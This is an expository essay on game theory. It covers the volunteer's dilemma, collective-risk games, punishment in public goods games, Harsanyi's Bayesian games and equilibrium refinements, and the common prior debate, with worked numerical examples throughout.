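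The game is in equilibrium when exactly one person helps, but strangers may have no way of settling who that will be, and each would prefer it to be someone else. If nothing sets the bystanders apart, the natural equilibrium is for all of them to help with the same probability. This is stable only if helping and staying back are equally good on average. Helping always brings 3, while staying back brings 4 if anyone else helps and 0 if no one does. The two are therefore equally good when the chance that all the others stay back is one quarter.

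With two bystanders, each must therefore stay back with probability ¼, and the chance that nobody helps is ¼ × ¼, or about 6 per cent. With ten, the chance that the other nine all stay back must be ¼. Each then stays back with probability (¼)^(1/9), or about 0.86, and the chance that nobody helps is about 0.86 × ¼, or 21 per cent. As the group grows, this chance approaches 25 per cent. A bystander can expect 3 in a group of any size, the same as they would get by helping, so bystanders gain nothing from having more people who could help.

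Diekmann considered a possible solution called *superrationality*, in which everyone picks the probability of helping that would be best if all picked the same one. Ten superrational bystanders would each help about a third of the time. The chance that nobody helps would fall below 2 per cent, and each bystander's expected payoff would be about 3.6. But this is not an equilibrium, because anyone who trusted the other nine to follow this rule could expect 3.9 by not helping.

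*Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) notes that in experiments each person helps less in a larger group, but researchers typically don't find that it becomes less likely that anyone helps. Uncertainty may be part of the reason. Weesie (1994), in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, found that larger groups may provide the good more often if people are unsure enough of one another's costs and benefits. A larger group is more likely to include someone who finds helping easy.

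### Risking a shared disaster

In the *collective-risk game*, a group must reach a target or risk losing what its members have saved. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, they each put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool, then see what everyone gave. If the pool reaches 120 units, they keep their remaining money; otherwise, a catastrophe destroys all of it with probability *p*. The game is a small model of climate policy. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018) notes that in the original version the money went towards a newspaper advertisement about climate change.

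Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, worked out the equilibria before using the game to test language models. Suppose that the players care only about their average winnings and that the pool will hold exactly 120. A player whose total contribution is *x* will keep 40 − *x*. Anyone who gives less makes the group miss the target, and a player who is going to do that does best to give nothing and hope, which is worth 40(1 − *p*) on average. Staying in is at least as good if

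40 − *x* ≥ 40(1 − *p*), or *x* ≤ 40*p*.

Nobody will therefore give more than 40*p*, so six players will give at most 240*p* in total. They can reach 120 only if *p* is at least one half, in which case an equal split of 20 each is an equilibrium.

The equal split is never the only equilibrium. If nobody else contributes, a player's own 40 units can't reach the target of 120, so everyone giving nothing is also an equilibrium at every level of risk. When the risk is high, very unequal splits can be equilibria too. At *p* = 0.9 a player will give up to 36 rather than let the group fail, so three players might give 36 each and a fourth 12, while the other two give nothing.

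When *p* is below one half, the group does better on average by giving nothing. At *p* = 0.1 the players average 36 each if they give nothing and 20 if they reach the target. When *p* is above one half, the game resembles a stag hunt. Consider a player who must give either 20 or nothing, while the others will either give the 100 needed from them or fall hopelessly short. Giving 20 is the better choice if the player thinks the chance that the others will do their part is more than (1 − *p*)/*p*. This threshold is two thirds when *p* is 0.6, but only one ninth when *p* is 0.9. Players need less confidence in the others when the danger is greater, because a player who gives nothing is then less likely to keep anything.

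As a model of climate change, the game leaves out the passage of time, because the people who would pay to prevent the disaster are also the ones who would suffer it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nations may be in that position, since they last for centuries, but individuals are not. People who are old and rich now can leave most of the harm from their consumption to later generations, so they wouldn't be better off even if their whole generation consumed less.

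### Why repetition helps less in a group

The prospect of future dealings can make cooperation rational in pairs and, in principle, in groups. Suppose that the four players repeat the public goods game indefinitely, and that each contributes everything until someone fails to, and nothing afterwards. A player who defects gains 12 once, by getting 44 instead of 32, and then loses 12 in every later round, by getting 20 instead of 32. Defecting therefore brings no net gain if the chance of another round is always at least one half, the same threshold as for Claudia and Laura.

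The political theorist Michael Taylor studied such conditional cooperation in *The Possibility of Cooperation* (1987). If players cooperate on condition that enough others do, part of a group can keep cooperating while the rest free-ride. In the public goods game, three players can keep contributing even if a fourth never does. Each of the three gets 24 per round. A contributor who stopped would get 36 in that round and, if the other two then stopped as well, 20 in each later round. That is a gain of 12 followed by a loss of 4 in each later round, so stopping brings no net gain if the chance of another round is at least three quarters. Two players can't sustain cooperation on their own, because they would get only 16 each, less than the 20 they get when nobody contributes.

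With the same figures, the threat against a lone free-rider is weak because the three contributors would have to cut their own payoffs from 24 to 20 to carry it out. Pettit thought that a free-rider would not believe such a threat, whereas a foul dealer has to take it seriously. Permanent retaliation does pass Selten's test, as it does in two-player games, because nobody gains by contributing again alone. But the three would gain by contributing again *together*, and a free-rider may well expect them to.

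Under Sugden's Humean rule, people withhold help only from the guilty. They can do this when they deal with one another in pairs, but if a thousand people own a meadow, they cannot deny just one of them the benefit of draining it. *When Punishment Pays* (2013) explains that reciprocity breaks down in larger groups because retaliating against one defector damages everyone's cooperation.

Mistakes make this worse. If each person accidentally fails to contribute in one round out of a hundred, a pair gets through 98 per cent of rounds without a mistake, but a group of a hundred gets through only 37 per cent. Under a rule that ends cooperation after a single failure, cooperation in the larger group would last less than two rounds on average. A more forgiving rule would allow cooperation to survive accidents, but it would also let a few people free-ride on purpose. And if members can see only the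 total, they can't tell who fell short or whether it was deliberate.

A group can sometimes expel a defector instead. If the remaining members would be worse off in a smaller group, the defector may doubt that they will do it. *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (1989) shows that expulsion can nonetheless sustain cooperation, even when everyone knows how many rounds there will be. Expulsion works only if the group can exclude people from the good, as it can with a club or a shared well but not with clean air.

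### Who pays for punishment?

Players can use fines to punish only the free-riders. Suppose a player can spend units after each round of the public goods game to deduct three times as many from someone else. A free-rider gains 12 units by keeping 20 instead of contributing them, so a certain loss of 15 would deter them. The punisher would have to spend 5 units to impose that loss.

In the last round, however, punishment comes too late to change anyone's contribution, so a punisher gives up 5 units and gains nothing. Players who care only about their own payoffs won't do it, so the threat is empty, like Laura's plan to cheat a partner she would actually repay. If there are more rounds to come, punishing the free-rider may get them to contribute. The punisher then gets 8 more units per round, but so do the other two contributors, who gave up nothing to punish. Each of the three would punish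 if nobody else were going to, but would rather someone else did it, which is the volunteer's dilemma again.

In a larger group, punishing a free-rider may not be worth any one member's while. With a hundred players and a multiplier of 1.6, a free-rider gains almost 20 units by not contributing, so an effective fine costs the punisher about 7. Each person's full contribution pays only 0.32 to every member, so the punisher would need 22 rounds to get the money back. The group as a whole would recover the cost of the fine in three rounds, counting what the free-rider loses.

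People who contribute but leave the punishing to others are *second-order free-riders*. They do better than those who punish, and *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (2015) describes how, if the more successful behaviour spreads, punishers may dwindle until ordinary free-riders go unpunished. Fining the second-order free-riders too leaves the same problem, because someone must bear the burden of imposing those fines. *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations* (2021) lists conditions under which models solve both free-riding problems at once, including competition between groups, concern for reputation and the freedom to stay out of the game. Much the same conditions favour cooperation without punishment.

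Hobbes's solution was a sovereign with the power to punish anyone. Pettit also thought that many of these problems need political action, partly because there is often more than one way to cooperate. For instance, people who agree that they need rules of property may disagree about which rules, and a state can choose one set and enforce it.

Punishment can sustain a rule whether or not the rule is good. The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed that a group can sustain cooperation even if only some of its members are willing to punish. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who are willing to punish can make almost any norm stable. The fine of 15 that makes a free-rider contribute would also make someone pay 12 units towards a ceremony that benefits nobody.

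## How Harsanyi turned unknown motives into a solvable game

Claudia could safely keep her promise once she knew that Laura would feel guilty about breaking hers. People seldom know this about strangers. On the British television show *Golden Balls*, two contestants each secretly choose to "split" or "steal" a sum of money. Bonanno (2015), in a textbook on game theory, imagines Sarah and Steven playing for $100,000. They get half each if both split, and nothing if both steal. If only one steals, that player takes everything.

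A greedy Sarah has reason to steal. But if she cares about fairness, and would rather Steven got the money than nobody did, she does better by splitting, whatever he does. Bonanno calls the table of prizes a *game-frame*, because it becomes a game only when someone adds the players' preferences. Steven can see the prizes but not Sarah's preferences, so he doesn't know which game he is playing.

Harsanyi presented a general method for such cases at a conference in Princeton in April 1965. He revised it with the help of discussions that autumn at a Jerusalem workshop whose participants included Aumann and Selten, and published it in three parts in 1967 and 1968.

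### A regress of guesses

Suppose that Claudia and Laura play the prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs, choosing at the same time, and that each would feel guilt that lowers her payoff by 2 if she defected while the other cooperated. Defecting then gives Claudia 1 whatever Laura does, because guilt reduces the payoff from defecting on a cooperator from 3 to 1. Cooperating gives her 2 if Laura cooperates and 0 if Laura defects. These are the payoffs of the stag hunt, so Claudia wants to cooperate if she thinks Laura probably will. Laura is in the same position, but neither knows whether the other would feel guilt.

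Claudia must ask whether Laura has a conscience, since Laura will defect if she has none. But even a conscientious Laura will defect if she thinks Claudia is a cheat, so Claudia must also ask what Laura thinks of her. Laura must ask the same about Claudia. Each must then consider what the other thinks she thinks, in an endless regress. Harsanyi called a player's beliefs about the other's payoffs *first-order expectations*, beliefs about the other's first-order expectations *second-order expectations*, and so on. He thought this regress was the main reason the theory of games with incomplete information had made so little progress.

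The problem gets worse with more players, because in a game with *n* players, each has *n* − 1 first-order expectations and (*n* − 1)² second-order ones. Each of the thousand owners of Hume's meadow would need 999 of the first kind and 998,001 of the second. Beyond the first order, an expectation is also a probability distribution over other people's probability distributions. Aumann had shown that mathematicians could define such objects properly, but Harsanyi expected any model built from them to be extremely cumbersome.

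### Packing a person into a type

Harsanyi began by reducing the number of things players could be ignorant about. Players may not know what physical results their strategies will have, how much a given player values those results, or which strategies a given player can use. The first two are both ignorance of payoffs, since a payoff is the value a player puts on a result.

He dealt with the third by treating an unavailable strategy as an available one with a payoff so terrible that the player would never choose it. If a farmer can't tell whether his neighbour's back is too bad for harvesting, the model lets the neighbour help even if it is, but gives him a ruinous payoff for doing so. The model can still predict what the neighbour will do, but it doesn't distinguish inability from extreme reluctance. That distinction could affect what we think of him, because we don't usually blame people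 for failing to do what they couldn't do.

If neither farmer can tell whether a storm will flatten the corn, each can use payoffs averaged over the possible weather. Facts unknown to everybody can be handled this way, which leaves only what players know privately. Harsanyi put everything a player privately knows that matters to the game, including the player's own payoffs and beliefs, into a list he called the player's *attribute vector*. Each possible list is a *type*.

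A type therefore includes a player's information as well as their character. Two equally conscientious Claudias are different types if only one of them has heard that Laura cheats. Types can also differ in what players know about each other's knowledge. Lecture notes from Ohio State University give the example of an auction in which every bidder knows what the item is worth to everyone, but none knows whether the others know this too.

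Harsanyi assumed that players always know their own type, but his model still allows for people being wrong about how guilty they would feel. If nobody knows how guilty Laura would feel, she can use an average of the possible levels. If a friend knows her better than she knows herself, that knowledge is part of the friend's type.

### One lottery in place of endless guesses

Harsanyi imagined that the game begins with a lottery, which assigns each player a type drawn from a probability distribution they all know. Each player learns only their own type and then chooses. The players all know the rules and everyone's possible payoffs, but not which types the others drew. Their information is therefore imperfect, like that of card players, rather than incomplete, and game theorists already knew how to handle games of imperfect information. Harsanyi called the new game a *Bayesian game*.

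The two games are equivalent only if rational players deal with uncertainty as Harsanyi assumed, by assigning their own probabilities to whatever they don't know and choosing whatever gives them the highest expected payoff. Claudia will then act the same way whether she personally thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that Laura has a conscience or knows that a lottery gave Laura one with that probability. The conversion also requires that all the players' beliefs could have come from the same lottery. This assumption, called a *common prior*, is controversial.

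In *A Nobel Prize for Game Theorists*, Gul (1997) uses a die to show how the lottery resolves the regress. Someone rolls it in another room, tells one gambler whether the result is odd or even, and tells a second whether it is a prime number (2, 3 or 5). Both gamblers know this arrangement. Suppose the result is 2. The first gambler hears "even", so she thinks 2, 4 and 6 are equally likely and puts the chance of a high number (4 or more) at two-thirds.

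She can also work out what the second gambler might be thinking. There is a one-third chance that the number is 2, in which case he has heard "prime" and gives a high number a one-third chance. Otherwise he has heard "not prime" and gives it a two-thirds chance. She could also calculate what he thinks she thinks, and what he thinks she thinks he thinks. Nobody has to specify these layers of belief separately, because they follow from the fair die and the rules about who hears what.

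According to Gul, Harsanyi's work was so significant because he argued that *every* situation in which people have different information can take this form, even though life may seem to lack such clear rules. His argument covered uncertainty about results, preferences, options and one another's knowledge. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir formalized it in 1985, as did Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel in 1993.

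### Types, beliefs and equilibrium

A Bayesian game with players 1 to *n* has four further ingredients:

- for each player *i*, a set of available actions;
- for each player *i*, a set of possible types;
- for each player *i*, a payoff function *u*ᵢ(*a*; *t*), which gives the player's payoff for every combination *a* of actions and *t* of types;
- a prior *p*(*t*), which gives the probability of every combination of types.

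Write *t*ᵢ for player *i*'s own type and *t*₋ᵢ for the types of all the others. A player who has learned *t*ᵢ gets from the prior to a belief about the others by Bayes' rule:

*p*(*t*₋ᵢ | *t*ᵢ) = *p*(*t*ᵢ, *t*₋ᵢ) / *p*(*t*ᵢ).

The numerator is the probability of that combination of types, and the denominator is the total probability of all combinations in which player *i* has type *t*ᵢ. The rule works only if that total is above zero, so Battigalli (2023), in *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*, assumes that every type has some chance of occurring.

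A strategy is now a rule *s*ᵢ that says what each type of player *i* would do. With two types and two actions there are four such rules, including "cooperate if conscientious, defect if ordinary". A *Bayesian equilibrium* is a set of rules, one per player, such that every type of every player does its best given its beliefs and the other players' rules. In symbols, for every player *i*, every type *t*ᵢ and every alternative action *b*,

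Σ *p*(*t*₋ᵢ | *t*ᵢ) *u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ), *s*₋ᵢ(*t*₋ᵢ); *t*) ≥ Σ *p*(*t*₋ᵢ | *t*ᵢ) *u*ᵢ(*b*, *s*₋ᵢ(*t*₋ᵢ); *t*),

where each sum runs over all the types the other players might have. The left-hand side is what the player expects from following the rule, and the right-hand side is what the player expects from doing *b* instead.

Harsanyi's second paper, *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players Part II*, shows that every Nash equilibrium of the game with the lottery yields a Bayesian equilibrium of the original game, and vice versa. Nash had already proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may choose at random between actions. So a Bayesian equilibrium exists whenever the numbers of players, actions and types are finite.

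The guarantee can fail when there are infinitely many types, as when guilt can take any value on a continuous scale. In *Bayesian Games with a Continuum of States*, Hellman and Levy describe a three-player game, published by Robert Simon in 2003, that has no equilibrium of the usual well-behaved kind. They also identify a general condition that guarantees a well-behaved equilibrium in games where each type thinks only finitely many situations are possible.

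### Two players who may have a conscience

Claudia and Laura now play the simultaneous game without knowing each other's motives. Each is either *ordinary*, with the standard payoffs, or *conscientious*, losing 2 to guilt if she defects while the other cooperates. Let *q* be the probability a player assigns to the other cooperating.

| | Expected payoff from cooperating | Expected payoff from defecting |
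|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary type** | 2*q* | 1 + 2*q* |
| **Conscientious type** | 2*q* | 1 |

An ordinary player, like the soldiers, does better by defecting whatever *q* is. A conscientious player should cooperate only if *q* is above one half.

Suppose first that each player has a 40 per cent chance of being conscientious, independently of the other, so Claudia can't infer anything about Laura's conscience from her own. An ordinary Laura will defect, so even if a conscientious Laura is certain to cooperate, *q* is only 0.4. Cooperating is then worth 0.8 to a conscientious Claudia and defecting is worth 1, so she defects, and a conscientious Laura defects for the same reason. Both players therefore defect in the only Bayesian equilibrium, although there is a 16 per cent chance that both are conscientious and would have preferred mutual cooperation.

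Now suppose that consciences tend to go together:

| | Laura conscientious | Laura ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| **Claudia conscientious** | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| **Claudia ordinary** | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Each player still has a 40 per cent chance of being conscientious (0.3 + 0.1). But by Bayes' rule, a conscientious Claudia now believes there is a 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 chance that Laura is conscientious too. If conscientious players cooperate, she expects 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so she cooperates. An ordinary Claudia believes there is only a one-in-six chance that Laura is conscientious (0.1/0.6). She expects about 1.33 from defecting and 0.33 from cooperating, so she defects. Since Laura reasons in the same way, "cooperate if conscientious, defect if ordinary" is a Bayesian equilibrium.

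Both players cooperate in 30 per cent of cases and both defect in 50 per cent. In the remaining 20 per cent, a conscientious player gets 0 while an ordinary one gets 3. Conscientious players accept this risk, expecting the other player to defect one time in four. On average, a player gets 1.4, compared with 1 if everyone defected. Ordinary players gain as well, because they sometimes meet someone they can exploit.

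Universal defection is an equilibrium here too. If Claudia expects both types of Laura to defect, *q* is zero, and even a conscientious Claudia gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. She has nothing to feel guilty about either, because she has let nobody down. Two people of good conscience can therefore defect on each other for ever more, each behaving acceptably by her own lights. To escape, a conscientious Claudia must think that a conscientious Laura would cooperate with a probability above two thirds, since 2 × 0.75 × ⅔ = 1. (If both conscientious types cooperate with exactly that probability, this is a third equilibrium, balanced on the tipping point.)

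Doubt also raises the guilt needed for cooperation. With guilt of *g*, a player gains *gq* − 1 by cooperating instead of defecting. If she is certain that the other will cooperate, any guilt above 1 is enough, as it was for Laura in the Foole's game. At *q* = 0.75 her guilt must be above 1.33, and at *q* = 0.4 above 2.5. A person may therefore cooperate with friends but defect against strangers, even if she is equally conscientious with both, because she is less sure that strangers will cooperate.

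### Where the types come from

Hellman and Levy describe the widely accepted view that the random draw assigning players their types, such as conscientious or ordinary, before a game begins is a fiction, but one we need in order to understand how people choose once they know their own type. Even if Claudia and Laura are both conscientious, a modeller has to specify what an ordinary Claudia would do, because Laura can't rule out that Claudia is ordinary.

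Battigalli points out that the same mathematics can describe two different situations. In one, chance has made an initial move, such as a deal of cards, and the players have learned different things about it. In the other, there was no such move, and the players are unsure about one another. The prior needs more defence in the second situation because there is no actual draw from which to work out the probabilities.

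Harsanyi offered a more realistic reading, in which chance draws the *players* from populations that contain people of different types. The table of linked consciences could arise this way from fifteen large villages of equal size. In eight of them, three quarters of the people are conscientious, and in the other seven nobody is. Chance picks a village and then two people from it, who don't know which kind of village theirs is. The probability that both are conscientious is 8/15 × ¾ × ¾ = 0.3, and the other three entries in the table follow the same way. Claudia's conscience is evidence about Laura's because it shows that they live in one of the eight villages with conscientious people.

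On this reading, the prior belongs to an outside observer who knows exactly what the players know in common. But this isn't strictly a game, because the formal definition requires the players' identities to be fixed before anything happens. The lottery over attributes solves that problem, but it seems to imply that Claudia exists before she finds out whether she has a conscience.

Selten suggested another version to Harsanyi, in which each type is a separate player. The game then has four players: a conscientious Claudia, an ordinary Claudia and two corresponding Lauras. All four choose, and then a lottery picks one Claudia and one Laura whose choices count. The others get nothing. Each player always knows her own type, but the game needs fictitious players, so twenty farmers with two types each would become forty players. Selten's version also works if the players' beliefs could not have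 come from a single lottery.

Howson and Rosenthal (1974), in *Bayesian Equilibria of Finite Two-Person Games with Incomplete Information*, used the extra players in a Selten model to show that the Bayesian equilibria of finite two-player games with incomplete information match the Nash equilibria of *polymatrix games*, in which each player's payoff is a sum of payoffs from separate two-player tables. In the example, the conscientious Claudia plays one table against each Laura and weights the results by 0.75 and 0.25. Methods for solving polymatrix games therefore also find Bayesian equilibria.

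For players who can't make binding agreements, it doesn't matter whether they plan before or after learning their type. The plan that is best on average is also best for each type that has some chance of occurring. Binding agreements are another matter. Two friends who don't yet know which of them will fall ill may both be glad to share the doctor's bills, but once they privately know the state of their own health, the healthy one may refuse. Part II therefore treats Bayesian games as games of "delayed commitment", in which players can commit themselves only after learning who they are. (Harsanyi's moral philosophy makes use of the earlier standpoint, from which people don't yet know this.)

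Economists were slow to take up these ideas. Gul describes how Michael Spence, whose work in the 1970s explained how job applicants signal their abilities, struggled to interpret the probabilities in his model. Spence suggested they might be proportions in a population that had settled down over time. Gul writes that Spence would have seen that this reading was possible but unnecessary if he had known Harsanyi's papers.

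Harsanyi, Nash and Selten shared the 1994 Nobel prize in economics, the first awarded for game theory. Mäler said in *Award ceremony speech* that game theorists had considered incomplete information an insurmountable problem until Harsanyi's three articles appeared.

### When one player moves first

Suppose Claudia chooses first and Laura sees her choice before making her own. As before, only a conscientious Laura will repay a kept promise, and neither type of Laura will cooperate after a broken one. Claudia therefore gets 1 if she breaks her promise, whether or not she has a conscience. If she keeps it, her expected payoff is twice the probability that Laura is conscientious.

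When the players' consciences are linked, a conscientious Claudia expects 1.5 from keeping her promise and keeps it, while an ordinary Claudia expects only 0.33 from keeping hers and breaks it. Their payoffs from these two choices are the same, but they choose differently because they have different beliefs about Laura.

Taking turns should also rule out universal defection, because a conscientious Laura would want to repay a kept promise. Selten's test of subgame perfection doesn't exclude it, however, because a subgame has to start at a point where the player about to move knows exactly what has happened so far. Laura never knows this, since she can't see Claudia's type, so the only subgame is the whole game. Laura's plan could therefore be to break her promise whatever happens, and it would pass the test even though a conscientious Laura wouldn't carry it out.

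Game theorists therefore use a stricter standard for games in which players move in turn and have private information. A *perfect Bayesian equilibrium* consists of a strategy for each player together with beliefs at every point where someone has to choose. It has to meet two conditions:

- at every such point, including those the players never reach, the player's choice is the best one given those beliefs and the others' strategies;
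- wherever Bayes' rule applies, the beliefs follow from the prior and the players' strategies.

Laura's plan fails the first condition. If she is conscientious and sees a kept promise, she does better by keeping her own, whatever she believes about Claudia.

The second condition describes how people learn about one another. Suppose again that the types are independent and 40 per cent of people are conscientious. Claudia expects 0.8 from keeping her promise, so she would break it. She then hears that Laura once found a wallet and returned it. Conscientious people always return wallets, and ordinary people return them only when someone is watching, which is half the time. Out of a hundred people who find a wallet, 40 conscientious people and 30 ordinary people will return it. The chance that Laura is conscientious therefore rises to 40/70, or about 57 per cent. Keeping the promise is now worth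 about 1.14 to Claudia, so she keeps it.

Moves within a game can provide the same kind of evidence. If the first gambler in Gul's example saw the second betting on a low number, she could infer that he had heard "prime". She would then know that the number was 2, because she had heard "even" herself. She can make the first inference because she knows what he would have done in each case. In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, that knowledge comes from the players' strategies. Beliefs and strategies therefore depend on each other, and the theorist has to find both together.

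Bayes' rule can't be applied after a move that nobody was expected to make, because it would mean dividing by zero. This allows some equilibria with bad outcomes. Suppose a stranger at a station can offer to carry your bag. Nine strangers in ten are kind, and the tenth is a thief. If you accept, the stranger gets 1, and you get 1 from a kind stranger or −1 from a thief. If you refuse, you get 0 and the stranger, embarrassed, gets −1. If the stranger doesn't offer, you both get 0.

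In one equilibrium, both kinds of stranger offer and you accept, which is worth 0.8 to you on average. In another, you would refuse any offer because you believe that anyone who makes one is probably a thief. Strangers know this, so nobody offers. Your belief is consistent with the nine-in-ten prior because Bayes' rule would constrain it only if offers were sometimes made.

David Kreps and Robert Wilson proposed a more demanding standard, *sequential equilibrium*, in 1982. Beliefs after an unexpected move must be the limit of the beliefs that Bayes' rule would give if players made every unplanned move with some small probability, as that probability shrinks to zero. According to Gul, this was a critical step in bringing Selten's ideas into economics, partly because such equilibria are often easy to compute. Bonanno finds the condition on beliefs hard to interpret. The travellers' suspicion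 still meets this standard, provided that thieves are more than nine times as likely as kind strangers to make an offer by mistake.

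## Must the players share a common prior?

Every calculation so far about Claudia's and Laura's consciences has started from one table of probabilities that both women know. Under this common prior, their beliefs can differ only because of what each has learned, which here is just her own type.

Harsanyi defends the common prior by arguing that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities, as Aumann summarizes in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). On this view, if Claudia trusts strangers more than Laura does, she must have had different experiences of them.

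Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists assume that everyone starts with the same probabilities when they let everyone have their own tastes. Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice derives both separately for each person. One reply is that a belief about strangers, unlike a taste for jazz, can turn out to be wrong. But two people can weigh the same mixed evidence differently without either making an identifiable mistake.

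### A test for two players

Simple arithmetic shows whether two players' beliefs could have come from one prior. Let *a* be the probability that a conscientious Claudia gives to Laura being conscientious, and *b* the probability that an ordinary Claudia gives to it. Let *c* and *d* be the corresponding beliefs of a conscientious and an ordinary Laura about Claudia. If all four lie strictly between 0 and 1, a common prior exists exactly when

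[*a*/(1 − *a*)] ÷ [*b*/(1 − *b*)] = [*c*/(1 − *c*)] ÷ [*d*/(1 − *d*)].

Each side is a *cross-ratio*, which measures how much a player's being conscientious raises the odds she gives to the other player being conscientious. Under a common prior, both sides equal the probability that both players are conscientious times the probability that neither is, divided by the product of the probability that only the first is and the probability that only the second is. Hellman and Samet (2012) give a general version of the test in *How common are common priors?* and trace it to Harsanyi.

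When their consciences are linked, as in the earlier table, a conscientious Claudia gives odds of 3 to 1 that Laura is conscientious, and an ordinary Claudia gives odds of 1 to 5. Claudia's cross-ratio is therefore 3 ÷ ⅕ = 15, and Laura's is also 15. Together, the two players' odds fix the table's proportions at 3 : 1 : 1 : 5, so only one common prior fits.

Suppose Claudia and Laura have divided the profits of a joint venture, and each privately judges whether the division was fair. Each is certain that her own judgment is right but thinks self-interest sometimes biases the other's. Claudia thinks Laura judges correctly four times in five, while Laura thinks Claudia does so two times in three.

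If Claudia judges the division fair, she gives odds of 4 to 1 that Laura does too. If she judges it unfair, she gives odds of 1 to 4 that Laura judges it fair. Her cross-ratio, the first odds divided by the second, is 16. Laura's corresponding odds about Claudia are 2 to 1 and 1 to 2, so her cross-ratio is 4. A common prior would give both players the same cross-ratio, so no common prior could have produced both sets of beliefs.

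The two could also make a bet from which both expect to gain. Suppose Laura pays Claudia 1 if their verdicts match, and Claudia pays Laura 3 if they differ. Claudia expects to gain 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, and Laura expects to gain ⅓ × 3 − ⅔ × 1 = ⅓. A broker could charge each of them 0.1 for arranging the bet and be certain of a profit. *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* defends the common prior on the ground that players shouldn't leave such opportunities open to outsiders.

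If each thought the other judged correctly four times in five, both cross-ratios would be 16. One prior could then account for their beliefs about each other's verdicts, but not for their beliefs about who is right. Each believes he is always right himself, so a shared prior would have to make both always right. Their verdicts would then always match, yet each expects a mismatch one time in five. The test must therefore cover the facts in dispute as well as the players' types, or it will miss cases where both players overrate their own judgment equally.

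Beliefs rarely pass the test by chance, because once three of the four probabilities are set, only one value of the fourth passes. Hellman and Samet prove that, in finite games where each player has at least two types, consistent beliefs make up a vanishingly small part of all possible beliefs. The assumption can still hold, since beliefs with a common source would pass, but anyone who uses it needs a reason to expect such a source.

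### Agreeing to disagree

Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. In his words, such people "cannot agree to disagree", even if they have quite different information.

He illustrates this with a coin. Two people start out thinking every possible bias is equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. The one who gets heads gives the next toss a two-thirds chance of heads, and the one who gets tails gives it one third. When they tell each other these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to one half. If neither knows how many tosses the other has made, they may have to exchange figures several times, but they will keep revising them until they agree.

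The proof averages over the smallest set of possibilities that both people commonly know to contain the truth. If it is common knowledge that the first person's probability for an event is 0.7, then she would assign 0.7 whatever she had learned within that set. The prior probability of the event, given the whole set, must therefore be 0.7. The same argument applies to the second person, so his probability must also be 0.7.

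People with a common prior can know each other's opinions and still disagree, if those opinions are not common knowledge. Suppose someone draws a card at random from four numbered 1 to 4, and two people consider the chance that it is a 1 or a 4. The first learns whether the card is in the lower or upper pair, while the second learns only whether it is the 4. If the card is a 1, the first says one half and the second says one third, and each can work out the other's figure. But the second can't rule out a 3, and if the card were a 3, the first wouldn't know whether the second had learned that it was the 4. Their opinions are therefore not common knowledge.

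Sensible people seem to disagree openly, and Morris considered this perhaps the most compelling argument against the common prior. Aumann acknowledged that his theorem might count as evidence against Harsanyi's view, but he didn't think the evidence was conclusive, because people who respect each other may still suspect each other of systematic bias.

Lederman gives a related reply in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, which is that Aumann's proof also requires common knowledge of what the prior is and of how everyone updates it. Two jurors may share a standard for weighing evidence without being sure that they do, and so could still disagree after a long discussion. This reply defends the idea that the same evidence supports the same beliefs, but it does less to defend Harsanyi's lottery, because the players are supposed to know the lottery's probabilities.

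### Does the prior describe anything?

In 1987 Aumann argued that people who share a common prior and take a Bayesian view of the world must reach an equilibrium. Gul's *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998) offered two readings of that prior and objected to both. If the model represents only what the players believe now, there was no earlier stage at which they held a prior, so it is unclear what they are supposed to have shared. If there was such a stage, requiring everyone to hold the same prior conflicts with the Bayesian view, which lets people start from their own probabilities.

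Aumann's reply, also published in 1998, restated the assumption as the idea that people's probabilities should differ only when their information does. Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption under Incomplete Information*, answered the first objection more directly by stating the assumption in terms of the players' present beliefs. In finite games, a common prior exists exactly when there is no bet between the players that they all commonly expect to profit from. This gives the assumption a meaning even if there was no earlier stage. It doesn't show that reasonable people must satisfy the assumption, and Claudia and Laura, with their different views of each other's fairness, don't satisfy it.

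Hanson (2001) argues in *Why Common Priors* that two Bayesians must have the same prior if each thinks that whatever gave them their priors could just as easily have given each of them the other's. If Claudia thinks her trust in her own verdicts is an accident of upbringing, and that she might equally well have had Laura's outlook, she can't still favour her own. She can keep a different prior only if she thinks its origin was special in some way.

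Harsanyi took a more practical position in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III*. He recommended using a common prior unless there was a special reason not to, and showed how to extend his theory to inconsistent beliefs. He also discussed "spurious" inconsistencies, which arise when one player overlooks something that affects another's beliefs. The first player may be able to remove the conflict by describing the other with a longer list of attributes.

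The definition of Bayesian equilibrium doesn't require a common prior, because each type needs only its own beliefs about the others. Suppose a conscientious Claudia gives Laura a 75 per cent chance of being conscientious, as before, but a conscientious Laura gives Claudia 90 per cent and an ordinary Laura gives her 50 per cent. The cross-ratio is 15 for Claudia's beliefs and 9 for Laura's, so no common prior fits both. "Cooperate if conscientious, defect if ordinary" is still an equilibrium, because both conscientious players are above the threshold of one half. But the model can't supply a single figure for how often they will cooperate that both would accept.

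### Types that contain whole chains of belief

In *Formulation of Bayesian Analysis for Games with Incomplete Information* (1985), Mertens and Zamir showed that types don't depend on a common prior either. They started with the endless regress of beliefs that Harsanyi had wanted to avoid, and required the levels to be consistent with each other. For instance, if Claudia believes there is a 75 per cent chance that Laura is conscientious, her joint belief about Laura's conscience and Laura's beliefs must imply the same probability.

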